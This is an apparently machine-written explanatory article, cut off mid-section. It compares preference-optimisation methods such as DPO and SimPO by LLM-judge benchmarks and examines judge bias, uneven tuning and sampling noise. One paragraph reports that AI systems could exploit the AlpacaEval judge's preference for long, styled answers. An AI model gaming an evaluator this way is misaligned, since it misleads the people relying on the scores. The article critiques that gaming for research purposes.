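# Choosing Preference-Optimisation Methods by LLM-Judge Benchmark Scores, and the Risk of Overfitting to the Judge

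## What is being chosen, and how the three benchmarks score it

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. The model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as preferred, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards that answer. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, and researchers have since proposed many modifications to it. To compare methods, they usually train the same starting model once with each and have another language model, the LLM judge, assess the resulting models' answers. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are three benchmarks that standardise this assessment. Researchers report the scores and tend to treat the highest-scoring method as the best.

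The procedure is cheap and tracks human opinion well enough to be useful. But a method can also win by giving answers that the judge scores higher even though they are no better. How easily this can happen depends on what the methods change in the model and how each benchmark turns an answer into a score.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A language model pre-trained on a large body of text can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on examples of good answers. Preference optimisation starts from the resulting model, called the SFT checkpoint. Its training data are triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. People can supply the preferences, but often a model does. For the widely used dataset UltraFeedback, language models wrote four answers to each prompt and GPT-4 rated them (Wang,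 Jia and colleagues, *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, 2025).

The older route from such data to a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. They began from the usual RLHF objective, which seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises

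$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

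The best model, $\pi^*$, scales up the reference model's probabilities for answers with a high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and estimating it takes a lot of compute because it sums over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.

The awkward $Z(x)$ then disappears with the help of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The remaining expression contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid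 x)\big)$, the change that training has made to the log-probability of an answer $y$. Maximum likelihood on the preference pairs then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, write the loss for a single pair more compactly as $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The margin $m = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$ is how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, in log-probability, than the reference model does. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. This factor starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model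 already orders correctly lose influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how soon a pair's influence fades. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor falls to 0.12 when $m$ reaches 20, by which point the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown several hundred million times. Growth this large is plausible because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor reaches 0.12 at $m = 4$, when the ratio has grown about 55 times. A high $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the SFT checkpoint than a low one does. In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ weights an explicit penalty for moving away from that checkpoint. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that in DPO the constraint is implicit and acts through the reference model.

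### What the variants change

A variant alters the loss, the reference model or the weighting. Wang and colleagues set the objectives of the common ones side by side:

- SimPO drops the reference model, divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, and sets a target margin $\gamma$ by which the preferred answer should lead.
- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which draws the margin $m$ to a fixed value, $1/(2\tau)$, where DPO would let it keep growing.
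- KTO works on single answers that carry a good or bad label, and compares each with an estimated reference point, so the data need not come in pairs.
- ORPO needs no reference model either, and adds to the ordinary SFT loss a term for the odds of the preferred answer against those of the rejected one.
- R-DPO adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to DPO's scaled margin, so that a preferred answer which is also the longer one pulls less on the model.

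The same symbol can mean different things in different methods. SimPO also has a $\beta$, but its loss has no reference model, so $\beta$ cannot set the penalty for moving away from one, and a value that suits DPO is no guide to a value for SimPO. A method can be scored only through a candidate, which is a model trained with that method and one choice of its settings. Ten settings for each of six methods make sixty candidates, but a results table with one row per method shows only six of them.

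### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Most are short, and the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, gives a mean length of 165 characters. The tested model's answer to each instruction is compared with an answer from the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge is also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. It sees the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The win rate is the average of these probabilities over the instructions, times 100, so a judge that gives a probability of 0.6 every time produces the same 60% win rate as a judge that is certain every time and favours the model on three instructions out of five. The baseline scores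 exactly 50 against itself. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled (LC) win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

The models in method comparisons are much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo and usually score well below 50. Qu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, using eleven different methods, and the resulting models had raw win rates between 5.3% and 21.1%.

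### MT-Bench

MT-Bench grades each answer without comparing it with a baseline model's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which each sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the mean of the 160 grades.

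GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics problems twice each, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it did so in 3.

Grading answers one at a time is easy to scale, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences that a direct comparison would catch. The Llama3-8B results from Qu and colleagues fit this warning. All eleven methods score between 5.5 and 6.9 on MT-Bench, and three tie for first, so the scores give no basis for choosing among those three. LC win rates on AlpacaEval range more widely, from 6.4% to 22.7%, but the scales differ, so the wider range doesn't by itself prove that AlpacaEval is more sensitive.

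### Arena-Hard

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate strong models more clearly, and they automated the selection of prompts. They started from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, then clustered the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, including specificity, complexity and a need for domain knowledge. They dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics with an average below five. The resulting benchmark, Arena-Hard v0.1, has 500 prompts, two from each of 250 remaining topics, and most are well-defined technical problems.

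The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own solution and then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge does this twice for each prompt, swapping the order of the answers, because position influences the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it favoured whichever answer came first.

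That makes 1,000 judgments per model. Arena-Hard turns them into a score by using the Bradley-Terry model again, this time to compare models instead of answers. Each model $i$ gets a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. Arena-Hard fits the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most likely, and a model's score is its resulting win rate against the baseline. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of judgments at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the strengths again. It repeats this many times (100 in the comparison of benchmarks by Li and colleagues), and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

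Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini-2.5 as the judge, according to SourcePulse's summary of the benchmark's software, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. The port in NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit, has settings for o3-mini, which suggests that the baseline also changed. Scores from the two versions should not appear in the same table. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, varied the parts of the v0.1 pipeline for a single judge and found that the baseline and the wording of the judge's template had the largest effect.

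### Why these benchmarks became the standard

All three benchmarks are substitutes for human opinion, and the usual check on them is Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site sends a prompt to two anonymous models, votes for the better answer and then learns which models they were. The votes determine a rating for each model, much like a chess player's rating. By 2024 the site had collected over a million votes. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard, because internet users may focus on surface features and overlook factual errors, but it was the largest public human evaluation at the time. It is of little use for developing a method, because a rating rests on more than 10,000 prompts and no research group can collect that many votes for every value of $\beta$ it wants to try.

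An LLM judge does the job for a few dollars. LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0*, a page on a site that aggregates benchmark results, puts a run at under three minutes. Li and colleagues compared the three benchmarks on 20 chat models:

| | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 91.9% | 89.9% | 93.2% |
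| Pairs of models with non-overlapping 95% intervals | 83.2% | 22.6% | 87.4% |

Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 for the LC win rate across 38 models. Agreement on single verdicts looks equally good. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%.

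These figures come from the benchmarks' own developers. A more serious limitation for anyone choosing a training method is that they describe models that differ widely in quality. The 20 models in the table range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Llama-2-70B and Vicuna-33B, and most observers could rank many of those pairs without a benchmark. Candidates trained from one SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs are much more alike. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans nearly 100% of the time when two models were far apart in quality and about 70% of the time when they were closely matched. Choosing among preference-optimisation methods mostly involves comparing closely matched models, so the 70% figure is more relevant.

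Papers have nonetheless continued to rely on these benchmarks. Feuer and colleagues observed in 2024 that many papers reported results solely or mainly on them. Wang and colleagues used all three in 2025. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used all three, and based its claim to outperform earlier methods on them. In 2026, Qu and colleagues still ranked their eleven methods by AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

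Their table also shows that the ranking of methods can change with the base model. On Llama3-8B, the LC win rate rises from 6.8% for the SFT checkpoint to 19.2% with DPO, 19.7% with SimPO and 22.7% with LSC-DPO, their own method. On Qwen3-8B, LSC-DPO leads again with 22.1%, but SimPO's 16.8% is below DPO's 17.2%. A team choosing between SimPO and DPO on the results from just one of these models would therefore make a different choice depending on which model it was.

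### Inner loop, outer loop and Goodhart's law

A study like this involves two nested optimisations. The inner loop trains one model with one method, using gradient descent to lower the DPO loss or one of its variants on the preference pairs. The benchmark is not used in this loop. The outer loop chooses among the trained models by their benchmark scores. It can be run by a program, by a researcher who tries four values of $\beta$ and keeps the best, or by a field that adopts whichever method tops the published tables.

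Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wang and colleagues apply it to the inner loop, where a model that optimises hard for a reward learned from limited data can produce answers that score well on that reward but disappoint people. The law also applies to the outer loop, where the target is the judge's score.

AlpacaEval's makers designed it as a development metric for Alpaca, and they left length and style uncontrolled because the human raters in their data shared the judge's leanings. According to Dubois and colleagues, after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit those leanings in the judge more than human raters would probably have allowed. Longer answers had tended to be better in the original data, but length became a weaker guide to quality when developers had a reason to produce it for its own sake.

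### The three parts of a score

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep apart the ways in which a score can mislead:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{judge bias} + \text{sampling noise}$$

Take an invented candidate: SimPO with one particular $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which scores 46 on AlpacaEval.

True quality is the win rate the team would like to know. It might be how often careful human readers would prefer the candidate's answer to the baseline's, given an unlimited supply of prompts like those in the benchmark. Nobody observes this number, but suppose it is 40%. It is a separate question whether the benchmark has the right kind of prompts, and Li and colleagues concede that Arena-Hard's may tilt towards technical subjects.

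Suppose that the team could also run the LLM judge over the same unlimited supply, and that the win rate came out at 44.5. The difference of 4.5 points is judge bias. Perhaps the candidate writes long answers with many headings, and the judge scores these higher than careful readers would. The bias depends on both the candidate and the judge. A terser candidate might have a bias near zero, and another judge might underrate the long answers. Adding prompts would not change the 4.5 points. Feuer and colleagues trace such biases partly to the instructions in the judge's template and partly to the judge's unstated preferences, and they argue that no judge can pick a winner without some bias of this kind. Training may add to the bias. If GPT-4 rated the preference pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judges the result, the inner loop may already be training the candidate to match the preferences of the judge's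 model family.

The last 1.5 points are sampling noise. These 805 instructions happened to suit the candidate slightly better than most sets would. Its answers were sampled randomly, the judge's output can vary, and the training run depended on a random seed. This noise averages out over repetitions. A larger set of prompts reduces some of it, but only more training runs reduce the part that comes from the seed.

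A rival to this candidate with a true quality of 42, a judge bias of 1 and noise of −1 would score 42. The outer loop would select the first candidate by four points, although the rival is better by two. The first candidate wins because its bias is 3.5 points higher and its noise is 2.5 points higher. A bias shared by both would have cancelled out in the comparison.

Choosing a method whose score on the selection benchmark overstates its quality is meta-level overfitting. With two candidates it happens by bad luck, but with sixty it nearly always happens, because picking the highest score selects for judge bias and lucky noise as well as quality. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate its quality more than the average candidate's does. This can happen even if nobody cheats and no candidate sees the benchmark during training.

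## Setting up a fair comparison between methods

Published comparisons normally report the best of several candidates for each method, so a method's score depends on how many settings the researchers tried and whether they searched the right range. A method can win because its inventors tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) warned in *SimPO* that earlier work may have underrated its baselines in this way, and they searched settings for every method they compared. Later papers, including the one by Qu and colleagues, adopted much of their procedure.

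### The procedure in SimPO

1. Choose the starting models. Meng and colleagues used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in two forms. For the Base form, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model themselves on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations. For the Instruct form, they took the chat model that the developer had released, whose training history is not public. Every method starts from the same checkpoint.
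2. Fix the preference pairs. The Base models trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs. Each Instruct model wrote five new answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, a small reward model called PairRM scored them, and the highest and lowest became the pair.
3. Tune each method. Preliminary runs settled on a batch size of 128 and one pass through the data (one epoch) for all methods. The search then covered four learning rates, from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and the settings peculiar to each method.
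4. Generate answers to the benchmark prompts. On AlpacaEval 2 the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was 0.7 for Mistral-Base, 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama models. On Arena-Hard the models always took the most probable next token.
5. Score the answers and print the best result for each method.

The table below gives the search ranges for DPO and five alternatives, with their length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The number of runs is correct only if the search covered every combination with the four learning rates.

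| Method | Settings tried | Runs | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 Base | Llama-3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | – | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | $\beta$: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | $\tau$: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 16 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | $\beta$: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | $\lambda$: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 16 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
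| R-DPO | $\alpha$: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0; $\beta$ as for DPO | 48 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | $\beta$: 2.0, 2.5; $\gamma$: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO scores 3.6 to 4.8 points higher than the next-best method in all four columns. IPO, KTO and ORPO never score higher than DPO, and Meng and colleagues remarked that many variants show no advantage over DPO after tuning.

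SimPO had four times as many settings to choose from as DPO. That alone doesn't explain its lead, because R-DPO had as many as SimPO, and SLiC-HF, an older method that the table omits, had 64 and did worse than DPO. The range of values searched matters too. SimPO's best $\gamma$ was 1.6 on Mistral-Base, the top of the range, and 0.3 on Mistral-Instruct, the bottom. When the best value is at the end of a range, a better one may lie beyond it. Two months after the first version of the paper, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO at $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, both far outside the original ranges, and reached an LC win rate of 53.7%.

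That run also used better data, because a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, had replaced PairRM in choosing the pairs. The change raised DPO's score from 40.3 to 48.2. This 7.9-point gain is larger than SimPO's original 4.4-point lead over DPO on this model, so comparing methods trained on different sets of pairs mostly compares the data. With the better pairs, SimPO and DPO also had the same raw win rate, 47.5%.

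The learning rate can matter even more. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO at three rates after users complained that the released model had become worse at other tasks. The LC win rate was 38.8 at $4 \times 10^{-7}$, 44.6 at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and 53.7 at $10^{-6}$. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 77.9%, 77.0% and 57.4%. Choosing the rate by AlpacaEval alone would therefore mean losing about twenty points in mathematics. On Gemma-2-9B, three learning rates gave LC win rates between 71.0 and 72.4, and mathematics accuracy hardly changed. So there is no general rule for how much a learning-rate search helps, and a team has to run one on its own base model to find out.

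### How much one setting can change the ranking

Qu and colleagues provide the clearest case. Their method, LSC-DPO, is DPO with a $\beta$ that changes during training. LSC-DPO adjusts $\beta$ after each batch so that the pairs' weight in training, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, stays near a target instead of shrinking as the margin grows:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta \, \exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta m - z^*)\big]$$

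Here $m$ is the average margin in the batch, $z^*$ is the target for $\beta m$, and $\eta$ is the speed of adjustment. If $\beta m$ is above the target, $\beta$ falls, which restores weight to the pairs.

To see how much the starting value of $\beta$ matters, they trained Llama3-8B from five different ones and kept the learning rate fixed. For plain DPO, $\beta$ stays at its starting value throughout. They included ε-DPO, another variant that adapts $\beta$. These are the LC win rates:

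| Initial $\beta$ | DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

DPO's score falls by 10.5 points when $\beta$ rises from 0.01 to 0.10, whereas the gap between LSC-DPO and SimPO in the main results is 3.0 points (22.7 against 19.7). At $\beta = 0.80$, DPO scores slightly below the SFT checkpoint's 6.8, so preference optimisation yields no measurable improvement on this benchmark.

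The same table supports very different claims about LSC-DPO. Its lead over DPO is 3.5 points if both start at 0.01 and 10.4 points if both start at 0.10. If a team tunes DPO to 0.01 but leaves LSC-DPO at 0.10, DPO leads by 0.1 points. A value of 0.10 is a plausible choice, since it is in the DPO grid that Meng and colleagues searched, and Qu and colleagues used it for experiments on another dataset, Anthropic-HH.

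The sweep probably exaggerates how bad $\beta = 0.10$ is. A high $\beta$ keeps the model close to the SFT checkpoint, and a higher learning rate might have recovered some of the lost score. DPO's best score is also uncertain, because scores were still rising as $\beta$ fell to 0.01, the lowest value in the sweep.

Tuning may also explain part of a disagreement about how far SimPO leads DPO. Meng and colleagues found a lead of 3.8 points on the Base form of Llama-3-8B. Qu and colleagues followed their setup, with the same base model and datasets, and found a lead of 0.5. Qu and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas Meng and colleagues' search had chosen $6 \times 10^{-7}$ for SimPO on this model. The difference in learning rate is small, and chance or details of the evaluation could account for the rest of the disagreement.

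### The same search for every method

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, designed their comparison of eight methods to remove the inequality. They gave each method at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, for a total of at least 24 candidates per method for each model and task. All methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same preference pairs.

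Two of the eight methods, ORPO and its relative ASFT, did not fit this scheme. They normally train straight from the pre-trained model, with an SFT term in the loss and no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT term into a separate stage before preference optimisation and later added a $\beta$. On Llama-3.1-8B, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's LC win rate from 14.8 to 24.1, compared with 23.4 for DPO. When they started from the SFT checkpoint but kept the SFT term in the loss, ORPO scored 13.4. Meng and colleagues had used a similar setup in the comparison where ORPO trailed DPO by six points on Llama-3-Base. ORPO's low rank in earlier tables therefore seems to come from the SFT term and not from how it compares answers, although one can object that ORPO without that term is no longer ORPO.

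With all eight in a common form, the losses differ in two respects. One is the score that a loss assigns to an answer. DPO scores it by $s_\theta(y)$, the change in log-probability since the SFT checkpoint. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, $o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability after normalisation for length. The other difference is how the loss uses the two scores. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between them, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. ORPO and ASFT have the same score and differ only in this:

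$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,o(y_w) - o(y_l)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, o(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, o(y_l)\big)$$

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, while APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise. With Llama-3.1-8B, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods scored between 13.5 and 17.3. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and no other division separates the scores as well, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. With Mistral-7B, every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard and on both AlpacaEval win rates. The form of the score made no consistent difference.

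The scores give little reason to prefer one pairwise method over another. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Arena-Hard confidence intervals of all four methods overlap. The leader also changes with the benchmark. On Mistral-7B, SimPO ranks first on Arena-Hard, but IPO has the highest LC win rate.

In some settings, even the gap between the two groups disappeared. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won over 90% of comparisons with reference summaries, and a pointwise method, APO-Zero, came first with 92.6%. With the same model on UltraFeedback, a much harder task, no method led consistently.

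Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses do worse than pairwise ones because they waste model capacity. Adding the same constant to both answers' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so pointwise training uses capacity to shift the scores for a whole prompt even when the model already orders the answers correctly. The model has capacity to spare on an easy task and too little on a very hard one for either kind of loss to get far, so the difference appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They support this explanation with controlled experiments, but nobody can yet calculate in advance whether a given model and dataset fall into that middle range.

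With a limited budget, the results favour choosing any pairwise loss and using the training runs to tune $\beta$ and the learning rate. The results still rest on each method's best benchmark scores, which are inflated by chance, but an equal search makes that inflation similar across methods.

### Gains from combining changes

A more optimistic result comes from Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*. They sorted the changes in more than ten variants into seven kinds, tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and combined the three that helped. One is SimPO's normalisation for length. Another, contextual scaling, multiplies the margin by a factor that depends on how uncertain the reference model is about the two answers' tokens. The remaining one is a compromise between DPO's reference model and SimPO's fixed target margin. If $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between the two answers'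 average log-probabilities per token under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model, the logistic function receives

$$\beta \Delta_\theta - \alpha \beta \Delta_{\text{ref}} - (1-\alpha)\gamma.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is DPO with length normalisation, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is SimPO. Values in between use both.

Zhao and colleagues added the changes to DPO one after another, and also removed each from the finished method. The first column of numbers shows the LC win rate after each addition, and the second that of the finished method without the change:

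| Change | After adding it | Finished method without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 41.88 | – |
| Length normalisation | 44.27 | 45.68 |
| Mixed reference | 47.45 | 50.52 |
| Adjusted learning-rate warm-up | 48.52 | – |
| Contextual scaling | 51.66 | 48.52 |

The total gain is 9.8 points, but the mixed reference's contribution depends on which other changes are present. Adding it raised the score by 3.2 points, while removing it from the finished method lowered the score by only 1.1. Adding it alone to plain DPO lowered the score by 1.7 points. Under a different judge, Llama-3-70B, the finished method scored slightly higher without it (64.64 against 63.94). The warm-up adjustment, which is not part of the loss, added 1.1 points.

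Length normalisation has the best evidence. It helped on its own, and removing it hurt most under both judges. But its benefit depends on the base model and the preference pairs. When Meng and colleagues added it to DPO, the LC win rate rose from 15.1 to 21.0 on Mistral-Base and fell from 26.8 to 21.7 on Mistral-Instruct. They attribute the difference to the pairs, in which the preferred answers tended to be longer for Mistral-Base but not for Mistral-Instruct.

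Much of RainbowPO's advantage over its rivals also depends on training length. After one epoch, RainbowPO scored 48.08 and SimPO 47.96. After three, RainbowPO reached 51.66, while SimPO, with its settings retuned, reached 48.40. The same treatment raised DPO to 43.65, so about 1.8 points of RainbowPO's original 9.8-point lead over DPO came from using a weaker DPO baseline.

The search also favours the new method. Zhao and colleagues tuned greedily, looking for new settings each time they added a change, so the finished method had been through several rounds of tuning. And because SimPO and length-normalised DPO are special cases of the mixed reference, if the search over $\alpha$ includes both ends, the chosen setting can't score below either of them on the benchmark used to choose it. Some gain is almost certain even if mixing doesn't improve quality.

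The gain over DPO is too large to be explained by this alone, and combining changes may well work. But the study covers only one base model and one set of prompts, and Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test such combinations. The two papers' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. Zhao and colleagues also found that several changes presented as improvements in earlier papers, such as IPO's squared loss, did not help a well-tuned DPO.

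### Hidden choices and how to spot them

Giving every method an equal search takes a lot of compute. Qu and colleagues report that one LSC-DPO run takes up to two hours on four H200 processors. At that rate, 24 runs for each of eight methods would take the same four processors about 16 days. Researchers may be tempted to save that time by copying the baselines' scores from an earlier paper.

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper is safe only if the same recipe gives the same score, and it often doesn't. Meng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for one epoch, on pairs that ArmoRM had chosen from five of the model's own answers per prompt. Meng and colleagues report an LC win rate of 48.2 for DPO and 53.7 for SimPO, while Zhao and colleagues report 37.95 and 47.96. If Zhao and colleagues had copied the 53.7, their own method, RainbowPO,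 would have ranked second to SimPO. When a baseline's scores match those in an older paper to the last decimal on several benchmarks, they were almost certainly copied.

Untuned baselines are easiest to spot in the appendix, where a careful paper lists the values tried and the value chosen for each method. It is a bad sign if the new method has a grid and the baselines have one "recommended" value each, or if all methods share a learning rate that suited the new one. If a chosen value is at the end of the range tried, the search should be wider. The results can also reveal an untuned baseline. If DPO barely improves on the SFT checkpoint while other variants improve a lot, its $\beta$ is probably wrong, as in the sweep above.

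Choosing a checkpoint or a setting by the test score is harder to detect. If a paper doesn't name a separate development set, it is reasonable to assume that the researchers used the benchmark to choose. Meng and colleagues say they relied solely on automatic metrics during development and report each baseline's best performance. Another clue is a setting that differs between base models and is the best one for each in a sensitivity analysis.

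Qu and colleagues used a separate part of Anthropic-HH to narrow LSC-DPO's hyperparameter $z^*$ to between 0.35 and 0.45, which is good practice. They then tried eight values on AlpacaEval 2, and their main table reports the best of the eight scores for each model: 22.7 for Llama3-8B at $z^* = 0.40$ and 22.1 for Qwen3-8B at $z^* = 0.35$. They describe these eight runs as a sensitivity analysis, not a search. But at 0.40, the best value for Llama, the Qwen model scores 18.9, below ε-DPO (19.4) and R-DPO (19.3). LSC-DPO's lead on Qwen therefore depends on which value is chosen from the range selected on the development set. On Llama, LSC-DPO scores higher than SimPO at all three values tried within that range.

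A paper should report its sampling temperature in the appendix and use the same value for all methods on each base model. Meng and colleagues tried five temperatures for Llama-3-Base using DPO, then used the best one, 0.9, for every method. If this choice favours any method, it favours DPO, so it can't explain the lead of their own method, SimPO. A paper that tunes the temperature on its own method biases the comparison towards that method.

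A chat template is the markup that shows a model where the user's message ends and its own answer should begin. A model can do badly if the template in the test differs from the one in training, and Meng and colleagues mention such a mismatch as a possible reason for their models' losses in mathematics. Readers can look for differences in evaluation without inspecting the code by comparing a public starting model's scores across papers. Before any preference optimisation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an LC win rate of 26.0 in *SimPO* and 22.92 in *RainbowPO*. The weights are the same, so the template, the temperature or something else in the evaluation must differ. If a new paper's starting model scores well below earlier figures for the same weights, its improvement over that model will look larger than it is.

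## How much of a win-rate gap is chance

Two equally good candidates rarely get the same score, even if a team tunes them equally and evaluates them with the same code. Tables often rank preference-optimisation methods on gaps of one or two points, so a reader needs to know how large a gap chance alone can produce.

### The standard error of one win rate

A benchmark's prompts are a sample from all the prompts that its makers could have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies ordinary sampling theory to them. If $s_i$ is the score on prompt $i$ and there are $n$ prompts, the standard error of the average score is

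$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_i)/n}.$$

About 95% of the time, the measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the win rate over an unlimited supply of similar prompts. If the model either wins or loses each prompt, and wins a share $p$ of them, the variance per prompt is $p(1-p)$. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is then 1.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500. At 20%, the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.8 points.

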